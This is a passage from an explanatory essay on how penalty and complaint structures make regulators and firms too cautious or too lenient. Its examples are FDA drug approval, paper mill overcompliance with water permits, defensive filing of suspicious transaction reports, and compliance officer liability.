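The standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, but the five for which it is too lenient account for about three quarters of all cases. We would not expect this pattern if fear of approving bad drugs were the only cause. A single standard for every disease will be too strict for some and too lenient for others even if the officials who apply it fear both errors equally.

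Given the same costs, approving a drug is better on average when the chance that it is useless is below *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). This threshold is 91% for pancreatic cancer and 42% for prostate cancer. A pancreatic cancer drug that only just passed would therefore probably be useless. Most would pass by a wider margin, and about 22% of all those approved would be useless. In return, the test would reject only about 1% of the drugs that work.

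The results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The results also depend on using a single value for side effects, *c*₁, even though many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment. Raising *c*₁ fivefold, with the trial size unchanged, would cut the best error rate for pancreatic cancer to about 12%.

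The FDA is also more flexible than a fixed 2.5% threshold suggests. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it can accept a higher risk that a drug will prove ineffective when patients have few other options. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the agency's faster programmes for serious diseases, but point out that the published descriptions of these programmes don't mention a looser statistical threshold.

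In early 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine a trial's results with information from before the trial. This could help avoid assuming even odds for every drug. But the guidance's first approach to judging success is to calibrate the trial to its Type I error rate, so the traditional limit on approving useless drugs remains a starting point.

### Reputation, patient groups and deadlines

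The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied what pushes the FDA towards approval. In his account, the agency's power rests on its reputation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of his book on the FDA, lists the parts of that reputation as getting decisions right, having the technical skill to do so, following proper procedures and showing compassion to the people affected. Approving a harmful drug damages the agency's reputation for getting decisions right, but a long delay can make it look heartless.

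Patients can make the regulator look heartless for delaying a drug only if their complaints get attention. In a 2002 paper, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease received more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. These differences remained after he accounted for many clinical factors. Changes in party control of Congress or the presidency had no apparent effect.

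AIDS activists were among the most effective of these groups. Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug, according to Olson (2002). Complaints from the activists, drug companies and other patient groups led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Under the act, companies paid fees that helped fund the reviews, and the agency was expected to work faster in return. Since 1997 the deadlines have been six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

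A missed deadline is easy to see, while the harm from a hurried approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Deadlines can therefore reverse the usual asymmetry. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe warnings. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested that the final stages of review, when officials settle warnings and risk-management plans, may have suffered.

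The penalty for missing a single deadline is mainly criticism. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. FDA officials disputed a related study that he and two colleagues published in 2008. Drugs whose reviews last until the deadline may also be harder cases, though the 2012 study used statistical matching to compare similar drugs. The 2012 study doesn't show that deadlines do more harm than good, because patients also benefit from getting good drugs sooner.

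In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right about deadlines, such short reviews carry a particular risk of safety problems after approval.

### When the refused party complains

In the drug cases, complaints from patients and companies partly offset the regulator's fear of approving a bad drug. If only wrongly refused applicants complain, as in the earlier welfare office example, complaints can even make officials too lenient. In Prendergast's model of such offices, an official is penalized if an investigation uncovers a mistake.

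Let *q* be the chance that the official's judgement is correct, *m* the chance of an investigation after a complaint, and *n* the chance of a check on an approval that nobody complained about. An official who thinks an applicant should be refused will do so only if

(1 − *q*)*m* ≤ *qn*.

The left side is the risk of a penalty for an honest refusal that turns out to be wrong. The right side is the risk of a penalty for giving in.

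Suppose the official is right 60% of the time. In this model a complaint always means a mistake, so it seems sensible to investigate every one. Without a complaint, an approval has a 40% chance of being wrong, and under Prendergast's simplest assumption about the cost of investigating, the office would check 40% of approvals. An official who honestly refuses then faces a 40% risk of a penalty. Approving against their own judgment carries a risk of only 24% (a 60% chance of being wrong times a 40% chance of being checked), so the official approves.

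The office can get officials to decide honestly again by investigating fewer complaints and checking more approvals. With these numbers, its best policy is to investigate 79% of complaints and check 53% of approvals, which makes the two risks equal. It may also make officials take longer to decide, since a more certain official has less to fear from a complaint. These measures leave applicants worse off, because the office corrects fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful approvals. An agency that seems slow and unresponsive to complaints may therefore be trying to stop its staff from approving applications too readily.

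Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police, for whom making an arrest is equivalent to refusing a benefit. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* reports that the department began investigating every complaint in 1998, up from 50–70% earlier in the decade. It fired 55 officers that year, compared with an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Drug crimes are a useful case because a suspect may complain about an arrest, but there is usually no victim to complain if the officer drives past. However, some of the missing arrests may have been wrongful ones, which the new policy was supposed to prevent.

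Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion about regulators who want to do a good job but also to look competent. In her model, a regulator can be tough or generous towards a company that knows which decision is right. The company publicises the regulator's mistake if it was wrongly tough, but keeps quiet if it was wrongly generous.

Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right only 60% of the time. If all of them follow their own judgement, outsiders who see a correct tough decision will think there is a 60% chance that the regulator is able. After a tough decision that proves wrong, they will put the chance at 20%. They learn nothing from a generous decision, so their estimate stays at 50%. An able regulator who is tough can expect an average estimate of 56%, which is better than the 50%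 from being generous. A less able one can expect only 44%, and so is tempted to be generous even when the evidence favours toughness. If reputation matters enough, less able regulators sometimes do so.

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulated American electricity companies in the 1980s. She reasoned that commissioners with longer terms would worry less about their next job and be more willing to review a company's prices when its costs had fallen. If companies were bribing commissioners instead, longer terms should lead to fewer such reviews, because a lasting relationship makes corruption easier. In the working-paper version, Leaver estimated that extending terms from five to six years raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. A one-year longer term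 was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household.

The results are evidence against the bribery explanation, but they are weaker evidence that commissioners fear criticism. Commissioners with longer terms also have more experience, which might make them more willing to start a review. Leaver tried to account for this with a rough measure of experience, but did not have data on individual commissioners.

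Both models predict leniency because officials hear complaints only from people they have treated harshly. Leaver shows that if the company, or some other group, publicised only generous mistakes, less able regulators would become too tough. Prendergast says his model fits best where the people harmed by a wrongful approval don't know about it or are too poorly organised to object. Whether a regulator is cautious or lenient therefore depends on which mistakes people complain about.

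Both refusing and approving a drug can lead to complaints. The manufacturer always knows about a refusal, and patients waiting for the drug may protest if they are organised. If the FDA approves a drug with severe side effects, the injured patients and their families can complain. But if it approves a harmless, ineffective drug for a fatal disease, the patients die as their doctors expected, and their families can't tell that the drug doesn't work for anyone. Officials who wanted only to avoid complaints would therefore be strict about side effects and more relaxed about effectiveness, especially for diseases with wealthy patient groups. For a disease with no such group, only the manufacturer would press them to hurry.

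## Pollution permits: plants that discharge less than the law allows

Excess caution is easier to measure in pollution control than in drug approval, where nobody can count the good drugs that a cautious regulator held back. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The permit sets numerical limits, and large plants must report their discharges every month, so anyone can compare the two.

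Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, used these reports to study 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, leaving out 1997. They looked at organic waste, measured by the oxygen that microbes use up as they break it down, and suspended solids. On average the mills discharged 38% of their limit for organic waste and 31% of their limit for solids. In a typical month about 1% of mills exceeded a limit.

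### How a fine on one mill affects the others

States issued only 39 fines for excess discharges of these pollutants over the whole period, with a median of $9,000. Regulators tend to fine the dirtiest mills, so comparing fined mills with unfined ones would be misleading. Shimshack and Ward instead compared each mill's discharges in the year after another mill in the same state was fined with its own discharges at other times, adjusting for the season, the year and the mill's long-term trend.

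After one mill was fined, the other mills cut their discharges of each pollutant by about 2.4% of the permitted amount, which reduced organic waste by about 6% and solids by about 8%. Shimshack and Ward also estimated the effect at different points in the distribution of discharges, to check whether the average had fallen only because a few violators returned to compliance. At the 25th percentile, where a mill uses 17% of its limit for organic waste, discharges fell by 2.6% of the limit. At the 90th percentile, where a mill uses 75% of its limit, they fell by 4.1% of the limit. Most of the reduction therefore came from mills that were already complying.

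*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005) found that fining a mill reduced the violation rate among mills in that state by about two thirds in the following year. The effect was almost as strong on the other mills as on the one fined.

Both studies rely on discharges that the mills reported themselves. Deliberate misreporting is a crime that can send employees to prison, and reported discharges were no higher when an inspector was present. The comparison with inspected periods is an imperfect check, because inspectors have to discuss their plans with the mill beforehand, which gives it time to clean up.

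The response to fines is also small compared with the gap it is meant to help explain. A mill that discharges 38% of its limit has 62% to spare, and a fine on a neighbour adds only about 2.4%. Shimshack and Ward set out to explain changes in overcompliance, not why discharges are always so low. Their method can't show what the mills would do without any threat of fines.

### Three reasons to stay below the limit

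The railway in Craswell and Calfee's model knew its own level of risk but not what level the court would allow. A paper mill, by contrast, knows the legal limit but can't fully control its discharges, because the microbes that clean its wastewater are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light, and equipment sometimes fails. The mill can only aim for a target below the limit to leave a safety margin.

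Suppose a mill's monthly discharges follow a bell curve around its target, and the mill will accept a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. If the standard deviation is 10% of the limit, the mill can aim for 77% of the limit. If the standard deviation is 25%, it has to aim for 42%. A mill with low average discharges may therefore still have reason to worry about fines. In Shimshack and Ward's data, mills that usually discharged less than half of their limit for organic waste committed about half of the violations.

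Let *z* be the discharge a mill aims for, *G*(*z*) the fine it would expect if the state punished every violation, and *P* the chance that the state does punish one. Raising *z* slightly increases the mill's expected fine at a rate of *P* × *G*′(*z*). A fine on another mill raises *P*, which matters most to mills with a large *G*′(*z*). Shimshack and Ward estimated *G*′(*z*) from each mill's past variation and found this pattern for organic waste. For solids, a mill's response to the fine did not clearly depend on its risk of exceeding the solids limit, but it did depend on its risk of exceeding the organic waste limit. The same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill that reduces one also reduces the other.

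A second possible reason is fear that an inspector will mistake a lawful plant for a violator, which Vinogradov and Shadrina (2018) modelled in *Discouragement through incentives*. For example, a project might earn 120 if it breaks the rules, 110 if it complies, and 108 if it also adds enough safeguards that no inspector could fault it. Suppose inspectors miss a fifth of violations, and the regulator sets the expected penalty just high enough to make complying more profitable than violating. The firm will then buy the extra safeguards if inspectors wrongly fail more than about 13% of compliant projects. They note that such mistakes leave few traces, since firms may be afraid to appeal or may avoid activities where mistakes are likely. But this fear is less plausible for water permits, where the main evidence of a violation is the plant's own measurement.

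The third reason is reputation. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, describe how managers talk about keeping a "social license" from neighbours, activists, journalists and customers. These groups can punish a company even for legal pollution, so a company that fears them has a reason to discharge less than its permit allows.

### Evidence that could separate them

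| Explanation | Discharges should be lower when | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | They vary more, or fines become likelier | Who lives nearby |
| Fear of a wrongful penalty | Inspectors make more mistakes | Variation in the plant's discharges |
| Reputation | Neighbours or customers care more and can find out | A fine on another mill |

Horowitz (2001), in *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, tested the first explanation on 764 plants, most of them sewage works. Plants whose discharges varied more discharged less on average, and the effect was large. But he predicted that even without random variation, plants would discharge only about 60% of their limit. Many plants in his data discharged about 6 milligrams per litre under a limit of 30, or 20%. For such a plant, random variation would explain about half of the gap between its discharge and its limit.

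Horowitz attributed the rest mainly to community pressure. *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) likewise found that plants in richer communities were less likely to violate their permits. This fits the reputation explanation, but richer towns may also be able to afford better equipment.

Horowitz also suggested that managers may have their own reasons for caution. When discharges vary from month to month, it is hard for a manager to prove that the plant strikes a sensible balance between treatment costs and fines. Keeping the risk of violation extremely low may be the manager's best choice, even if it costs the plant too much. Some managers may also not realise how far below the limit their plants' discharges are.

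Fines could also work as reminders to other firms. Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 facilities in the same states and industries as eight companies that had received heavy penalties. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could name some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% had taken some action after hearing about such a case. Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of enforcement mostly prompts firms to check their routines and reassures them that complying isn't foolish.

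When Shimshack and Ward included fines for other kinds of violation, they no longer found a significant effect. If fines were only reminders, a fine for late paperwork might be expected to reduce discharges too. Shimshack and Ward also found that discharges of organic waste were higher after violations that the state had left unpunished. Both results fit better with mills adjusting to the risk of a fine than with fines acting only as reminders.

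Public scrutiny matters as well. In *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, Chakraborti studied 264 municipal plants in three states, where monitoring of river water fell by 70%. The affected plants increased their discharges of organic waste by 18–39% compared with the others. River monitoring can alert both regulators and residents, so the study doesn't show which of them the plants had worried about.

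A better test would be to apply the limit to a plant's annual average instead of its monthly average, so that good and bad months partly cancel out. In the bell-curve example, if months vary independently, a plant with a monthly standard deviation of 25% of the limit could raise its target from 42% to 83% of the limit and still exceed the limit only one year in a hundred. Discharges should therefore rise sharply if the safety margin is the main reason for overcompliance, but stay about the same if plants mainly want to please their neighbours. Horowitz predicted an increase, and expected an even larger problem if plants could trade permits, because they could sell permits in good months and buy them in bad ones, and so discharge their full allowance on average.

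### When overcompliance benefits the public

A mill that discharges less than its permit allows prevents pollution, but the extra treatment costs money. The treatment is worth that money to society if the limit is too loose, but not if it is already strict enough.

Most plants in Horowitz's data had the same limit of 30 milligrams per litre, but the same waste probably does more harm in a small stream than in a large river. Overcompliance may therefore be worthwhile at some of these plants and wasteful at others. Shimshack and Ward argue that, unless limits are too tight, fines may benefit society more than we would estimate by counting only the violations they prevent.

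### Firms that violate because detection is unlikely

Punishment can make firms overcautious only if they expect it. Many regulators assume that most firms comply, and often quote Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. He supposedly said that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as the 5% get caught. Coglianese (2023), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, checked Bowles's memoir and found that Bowles was describing individuals under a wartime ban on pleasure driving. Bowles put the dishonest share at 2–3%, and had no systematic evidence for any of the figures.

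*Step Aside Chester Bowles* (Coglianese, 2023) draws on evidence from Cynthia Giles, who ran the enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for eight years. When she asked people, including career environmental specialists, how common serious violations are, they most often guessed 5–10%. According to Giles's *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), 72–75% of the roughly 7,000 largest water dischargers reported at least one violation each year from 2013 to 2021, and 20–25% typically had serious ones. In the early 2000s, the EPA ran largely random inspections in three other programmes and found violation rates of 34%, 49% and 61%.

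The 75% figure and the paper mill study, where only 1% of mills exceeded a limit in a typical month, can both be right. The study covered two pollutants in one industry, while Giles's figure counts any plant with at least one violation in a year. A plant with ten limits and a 1% monthly chance of exceeding each would break at least one of them in about 70% of years. The rate of serious violations is therefore better evidence than the 75% figure that many plants don't take enough care.

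Serious noncompliance with water permits may have fallen. According to JD Supra, the EPA reported a drop from 20.3% at the start of 2018 to 9.0% in 2022. But Giles cites an EPA figure of 29.4% for 2018, and a government audit that criticised missing and inaccurate data.

Punishment is rare even when regulators know about a violation. In the 2005 paper mill study, states and the EPA issued 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for 423 violations, or about $2,700 per violation. If fines were the only consequence, a mill would gain by neglecting its treatment for a month whenever that saved more than $2,700. Most mills still stayed far below their limits, which suggests that they also feared harsher penalties later or damage to their reputation.

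The Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, counted 3,001 facilities whose serious water violations went back at least three years. Only 2% of facilities with water violations had faced any enforcement action in the past year. The federal government filed 16 civil lawsuits against polluters in the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year, although it settled more of the simpler cases that the EPA handles without going to court. The EPA (2026) calls its policy "compliance-first" and says it combines enforcement with help for firms.

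Giles argues that a rule's design matters more than the industry it covers, and her main example is coal power. One rule required old plants to install modern pollution controls if they made major modifications. The controls could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies decided for themselves whether a project counted as a modification and didn't have to tell the government. The EPA or the Sierra Club, an environmental group, eventually sued 18 of the 25 largest coal power companies for violating the rule. The Acid Rain Program covered the same industry but required continuous emissions monitoring, and if a plant failed to report, the government assumed the worst. The program's violation rate was below 2%.

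## Suspicious transaction reports: when the safe choice is to act

Anti-money-laundering law punishes banks for failing to report a suspicious customer, so cautious banks overcomply by filing needless reports about lawful transactions. A cautious paper mill or drug regulator instead does less, by discharging less waste or approving fewer drugs.

### The duty to report

Money laundering usually means moving criminal money so that it appears lawful, but the term now also covers moving lawful money to finance terrorism. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, a rule that criminals evade by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the government added a duty to report any activity that a bank considers suspicious, and left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't plan around it. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN),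 which forwards them to investigators.

Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that the penalties are one-sided. Riggs Bank had to pay $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file reports, but the authorities don't fine a bank for reporting a lawful transaction. Filing a report takes a compliance officer half an hour to three hours. Federal law also tries to protect banks from lawsuits by customers they report, according to *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009). Most of the burden of a false alarm therefore falls on other people, including the investigators who waste time on it and customers such as Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, who was mistakenly reported.

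The bank has an action threshold like the firm's in the first example, with the cost of a report, *c*, in place of the firm's profit. It stays silent only if its risk of a fine *F* is below *c*/*F*. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $10 million, the bank will report any transaction with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a fine if unreported. Because the bank is punished for failing to report, a low threshold produces too much action instead of too little.

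### How the fine sets the reporting threshold

Takáts built a model to show how this can defeat the purpose of reporting. It follows a single transaction through four steps:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal that is either high (laundering is more likely) or low.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report.
3. Investigators see only whether the bank filed, not how suspicious the transaction looked, and decide how hard to investigate.
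4. If they prove laundering in a transaction that the bank monitored or ignored but didn't report, the bank pays the fine.

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then 1,080 transactions give a high signal, and 90 of those (8.3%) are laundering. The other 8,920 give a low signal, and 10 of those (0.1%) are laundering. Monitoring costs the bank $10 per transaction, and each report costs $100.

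The investigators' best effort depends on how likely they are to find something. If a success rate of *I* costs *kI*², and prosecuting a launderer is worth *v*, their best choice for a transaction with a probability *q* of being laundering is

*I* = *qv*/2*k*.

Suppose *v*/2*k* = 6. If the bank reports only transactions with high signals, investigators will uncover the truth about half of the reported transactions and 0.67% of the unreported ones.

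The bank's expected fine for not reporting a transaction is *qIF*, where *q* is the chance that the transaction is laundering, *I* is the success rate for unreported transactions, and *F* is the fine. If the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is about $560 after a high signal and $7.50 after a low one. A report costs $100, so the bank reports only transactions with a high signal. If the fine is $20 million, the expected fine after a low signal is $151, so the bank reports every transaction.

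| Fine | Reports | Share that are real laundering | Launderers prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 6 |
| $1 million | 1,080 | 8.3% | 45 |
| $20 million | 10,000 | 1% | 6 |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so its reports don't help investigators tell which ones are suspicious. Investigators put less effort into each case, and prosecutions fall from 45 to 6. Even if they spent as much in total as before, they would prosecute only about 16. The result is no better than with no fine, when the bank monitors nothing, but the bank has spent $1.1 million on monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this "crying wolf", and the published version of the paper, Takáts (2011), concludes that more reports can mean less information.

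Any fine between about $344,000 and $13.3 million gives the best result in this example. Below that range, the bank would do better not to monitor. The upper limit is *c*/(*qI*), the fine at which the expected penalty for not reporting after a low signal equals the cost of a report. Real banks see many degrees of suspicion, so raising the fine would first add reports on transactions that nearly qualified already, and the share of useful reports would fall more gradually than in this example.

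The argument depends on investigators being unable to tell strong reports from weak ones. Takáts assumes that a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report. If reports included a reliable measure of suspicion, or if investigators could easily check them against other records, extra reports would do much less damage.

### Lower fines and a fee per report

The obvious remedy is a smaller fine. Takáts points out that the banks in his model are honest informants, so a severe penalty distorts the information they provide. Economists often recommend severe penalties to deter criminals, but these banks aren't committing crimes.

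Takáts also argues that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators then work harder on unreported transactions too, which makes not reporting riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If the value of a prosecution rises by half in the example, the highest safe fine drops from $13.3 million to $8.8 million. A $10 million fine, which was safe before, would then make the bank report everything. The Patriot Act raised fines after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Takáts suggests this was an understandable mistake.

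He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. With the $20 million fine, a $60 fee would raise the cost of a report to $160. Staying silent after a low signal costs $151, so the bank would go back to filing 1,080 reports. Each report makes all the others a little less informative, and the fee makes the bank pay for that damage. The government could return the money to banks as a group, since the fee only has to affect the decision to file.

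Sometimes a fine alone cannot make a bank monitor transactions without also making it report all of them. If monitoring costs $1,000 per transaction instead of $10, the bank will monitor only if the fine is at least $16.7 million, but it will report everything once the fine exceeds $13.3 million. Adding a fee of $27 per report makes a suitable fine possible again. However, like the flat charge for refusing transactions, this fee would also apply to banks that were right to report.

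Takáts also suggested a safe harbour, under which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for a certain period. This would reduce the pressure to file without changing the size of the fine.

### Reports and prosecutions in the United States

Takáts compared trends in American fines, reports and prosecutions. FinCEN's fines for missed reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of laundering barely changed.

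In 2005 FinCEN complained about "defensive filing", warning that financial institutions increasingly believed they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. This is more direct evidence of the motive than the trends are, though it comes from an agency that had to process the reports.

The trends fit the model, but they could have other explanations. The reporting system was new in 1996, so some growth was inevitable, and prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after 1999. The figures include only cases where laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out drug cases that a bank's report may have helped. American banks also have to report fraud and many other crimes, and more reports of those wouldn't necessarily lead to more laundering cases. Takáts acknowledges that the evidence is scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions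 for debate.

### Weaker evidence and tougher inspections in Italy

Italian data give a closer view of report quality, because the country's financial intelligence unit rates the reports it receives and dismisses those it considers unfounded. In 2009 Italy replaced fixed reporting criteria with a risk-based approach, under which banks use what they know about their customers to judge what is suspicious. Its supporters hoped this would lead to fewer useless reports.

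dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, found signs of the opposite. From 2009 to 2012, banks filed more and more reports relative to the volume of their business. Reports also rose relative to the crimes that generate dirty money, such as drug trafficking and fraud, and the researchers inferred that banks now required less evidence before reporting. The number of laundering reports that the agency dismissed was equal to 7.5% of those it analysed in 2008. This rose to 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010, then fell to 4.0% in 2011.

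Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the later improvement to a new computer system at the agency, not to better reports from banks. If they are right, the cost of caution moved from the banks to the agency, which had to buy technology and hire more staff to handle the reports. But the increase in reports per crime is weak evidence of lower standards, since banks that had become better at spotting laundering would also file more. The researchers conclude that banks missed less laundering after the reform, but they inferred this from their model because they had no data on misses.

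Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, tested how supervisors' pressure on a particular bank affects its reporting. They studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which 325 were inspected. Inspectors don't choose banks at random, so they compared the change in reporting at each inspected bank with the change at similar banks that weren't inspected.

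Banks filed about 18% more reports after an inspection. The agency gave a high rating to about 1.7 of the extra reports per quarter and a low rating to about 1.6, and the share with a high rating did not change significantly, which suggests that banks were not simply padding their numbers. The banks' own ratings improved more, with 17% more reports that they considered high-risk and 7% more that they considered low-risk. This might mean that they had become better at finding laundering or only that they wanted to look diligent.

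The increase came mainly from banks that supervisors had disciplined, with anything from a reprimand to a fine. Inspections that led to no such action had little clear effect. This supports the idea that banks respond to punishment, but it contradicts the fear that punishment produces mostly useless reports. Because the agency's ratings are only opinions, the later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), also examined what investigators did with the reports. It found that the increase included reports relevant to investigations, and it found some evidence that inspections improved the banks' screening skills as well as their effort.

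These results are compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that enforcement improves reporting up to a point. In the 2019 data, the median bank filed only two reports a quarter, so many Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. The study also measured the effect of an inspection, not of a much larger fine. Italian banks grade the risk of each report from 1 to 5, which gives the agency some of the information Takáts assumed it would lack.

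### Fewer reports in the Netherlands

Dutch penalties were far milder than American ones. According to Unger and van Waarden, the maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors received only 371 such cases between 2002 and 2007. In three quarters of them, prosecutors settled on a fine of €175 to €11,250.

The Netherlands also moved to a risk-based approach in 2005. Reports, excluding those about money transfers, fell from 50,631 that year to 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. In 2007 the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports suspicious enough to pass on, compared with 21% of all reports. Unger and van Waarden see this as support for Takáts, because low fines went with fewer reports and more convictions.

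However, the government also raised the threshold for reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000 at the same time, which would have reduced the number of reports regardless of what banks feared. Money transfers made up 88% of all reports in 2007, and the total including them rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, after two large transfer companies became subject to the reporting duty. The figures for the share of suspicious reports cover only 2007, so they can't show an improvement. The main evidence that the quality of reports improved is the rise in convictions, which may also have happened because laundering had become a separate offence in 2001.

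The Dutch agency could also compare reports with police files, tax records and bank accounts. Jewellery bought by someone with a very low income, for example, would stand out. Such checks make a weak report less harmful because investigators can discard it quickly, but they require citizens to accept that the state will combine a lot of private information about them.

Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could simply copy the low fines. American regulators rely on heavy penalties in many fields, and businesses there expect lawsuits and protect themselves accordingly. Dutch officials worked out the 2005 reporting criteria with the banks' trade association, and inspectors usually preferred advice to punishment. A bank in such a system may feel safe using its judgement for reasons largely unrelated to the size of the fine.

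### American reporting up to 2026

American banks and similar institutions filed 163,000 reports in 2000, 649,000 in 2007 and 733,000 in 2008. These totals are little guide to how useful the reports were. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, notes that nobody knows what proportion of American reports stem from real crime and what proportion banks file only to protect themselves. Counting the reports that investigators used wouldn't settle this either, since investigators may ignore a report about a real crime or learn something from one about a lawful transaction.

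A bank that files many reports can still be fined. The same article cites an analysis of leaked reports by the consultancy Kroll, which found that regulators later fined several of the banks that had reported the most transactions or the largest sums. Large banks would probably be among both the top reporters and the fined banks anyway. But regulators formally punish banks for poor systems of detection and reporting, which a bank can have even if it files thousands of reports.

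On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued answers to common questions to discourage unnecessary reports. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes the aim as freeing resources for the cases that matter most to law enforcement. According to BRG's *FinCEN Clarifies SAR Filing Expectations*, banks don't have to report a transaction merely because it is close to $10,000, unless there is a clear sign that the customer is evading the cash reporting rule. Earlier guidance suggested a new report every 90 days while suspicious activity continued. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* explains that this timetable is not mandatory, and that banks don't need a separate manual review after each report to check whether the activity has continued.

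The guidance also confirms that banks need not document a decision not to report, and that a short statement is enough in simple cases if they choose to. When a bank writes a justification for each decision not to report, silence also has a cost, so reporting becomes relatively cheaper. If each justification costs $40 in the earlier example, reporting costs only $60 more than silence, and the highest safe fine drops from $13.3 million to about $8 million. Dropping the paperwork, like Takáts's fee, therefore makes reporting more expensive relative to silence, but it has no effect at a bank that still keeps the records in case an examiner asks for them.

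The guidance doesn't reduce the penalties for a missed report, which may include personal liability for bank staff. A bank that follows the guidance must still trust that an examiner won't criticise its judgement if a customer later turns out to be a criminal.

FinCEN has postponed the date when investment advisers must start filing suspicious activity reports from January 1, 2026 to January 1, 2028. It has also proposed a wider overhaul of the rules for anti-money-laundering programmes. The consultancy BDO reports that comments on the proposal closed on June 9, 2026, and that firms would have roughly a year to comply after a final rule. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

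## Compliance officers and personal liability

Banks have a duty to report suspicious customers, but at most financial firms a chief compliance officer oversees the decisions about which ones to report. The officer also writes internal rules, checks whether staff follow them, and can often block a deal or close an account. Salespeople may earn commission on the business the officer allows, but the officer rarely does, and is the obvious person to blame if that business turns out to be unlawful.

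### How the officer's interests differ from the owners'

An officer in this position resembles the employee in the first example, whose threshold was zero. Real compliance officers do approve business, so they must also have something to lose by refusing. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) points out that they are employees whose jobs ultimately depend on the firm's profits. An officer who blocks too many deals will clash with the sales department, and perhaps with the chief executive.

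The owners of the firm in the first example would approve anything with a risk below 1%. Suppose that the trouble each refusal causes with colleagues is as bad for the officer as losing $50, and that a personal charge would cost the officer $250,000 in fines and lost earnings. If regulators charge the officer after one in ten punished violations, the officer's expected loss from a violation is $25,000 and the officer's threshold is 50/25,000, or 0.2%. The officer then refuses every transaction with a risk between 0.2% and 1%, although the owners would approve them.

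If regulators charge the officer after only one violation in a hundred, the threshold rises to 2%. The officer is then laxer than the owners would like, because a quarrel with the sales department is a bigger worry than a charge. But officers act on the risk they perceive, so one who greatly overestimates a small risk of being charged will still be too cautious.

Liability insurance and a firm's promise to cover costs reduce an officer's loss, but neither would repair a damaged reputation. Wessel (2017), in *Getting Personal*, quotes lawyers who advise compliance officers to check their employer's insurance and to ask for the promise in writing.

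### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

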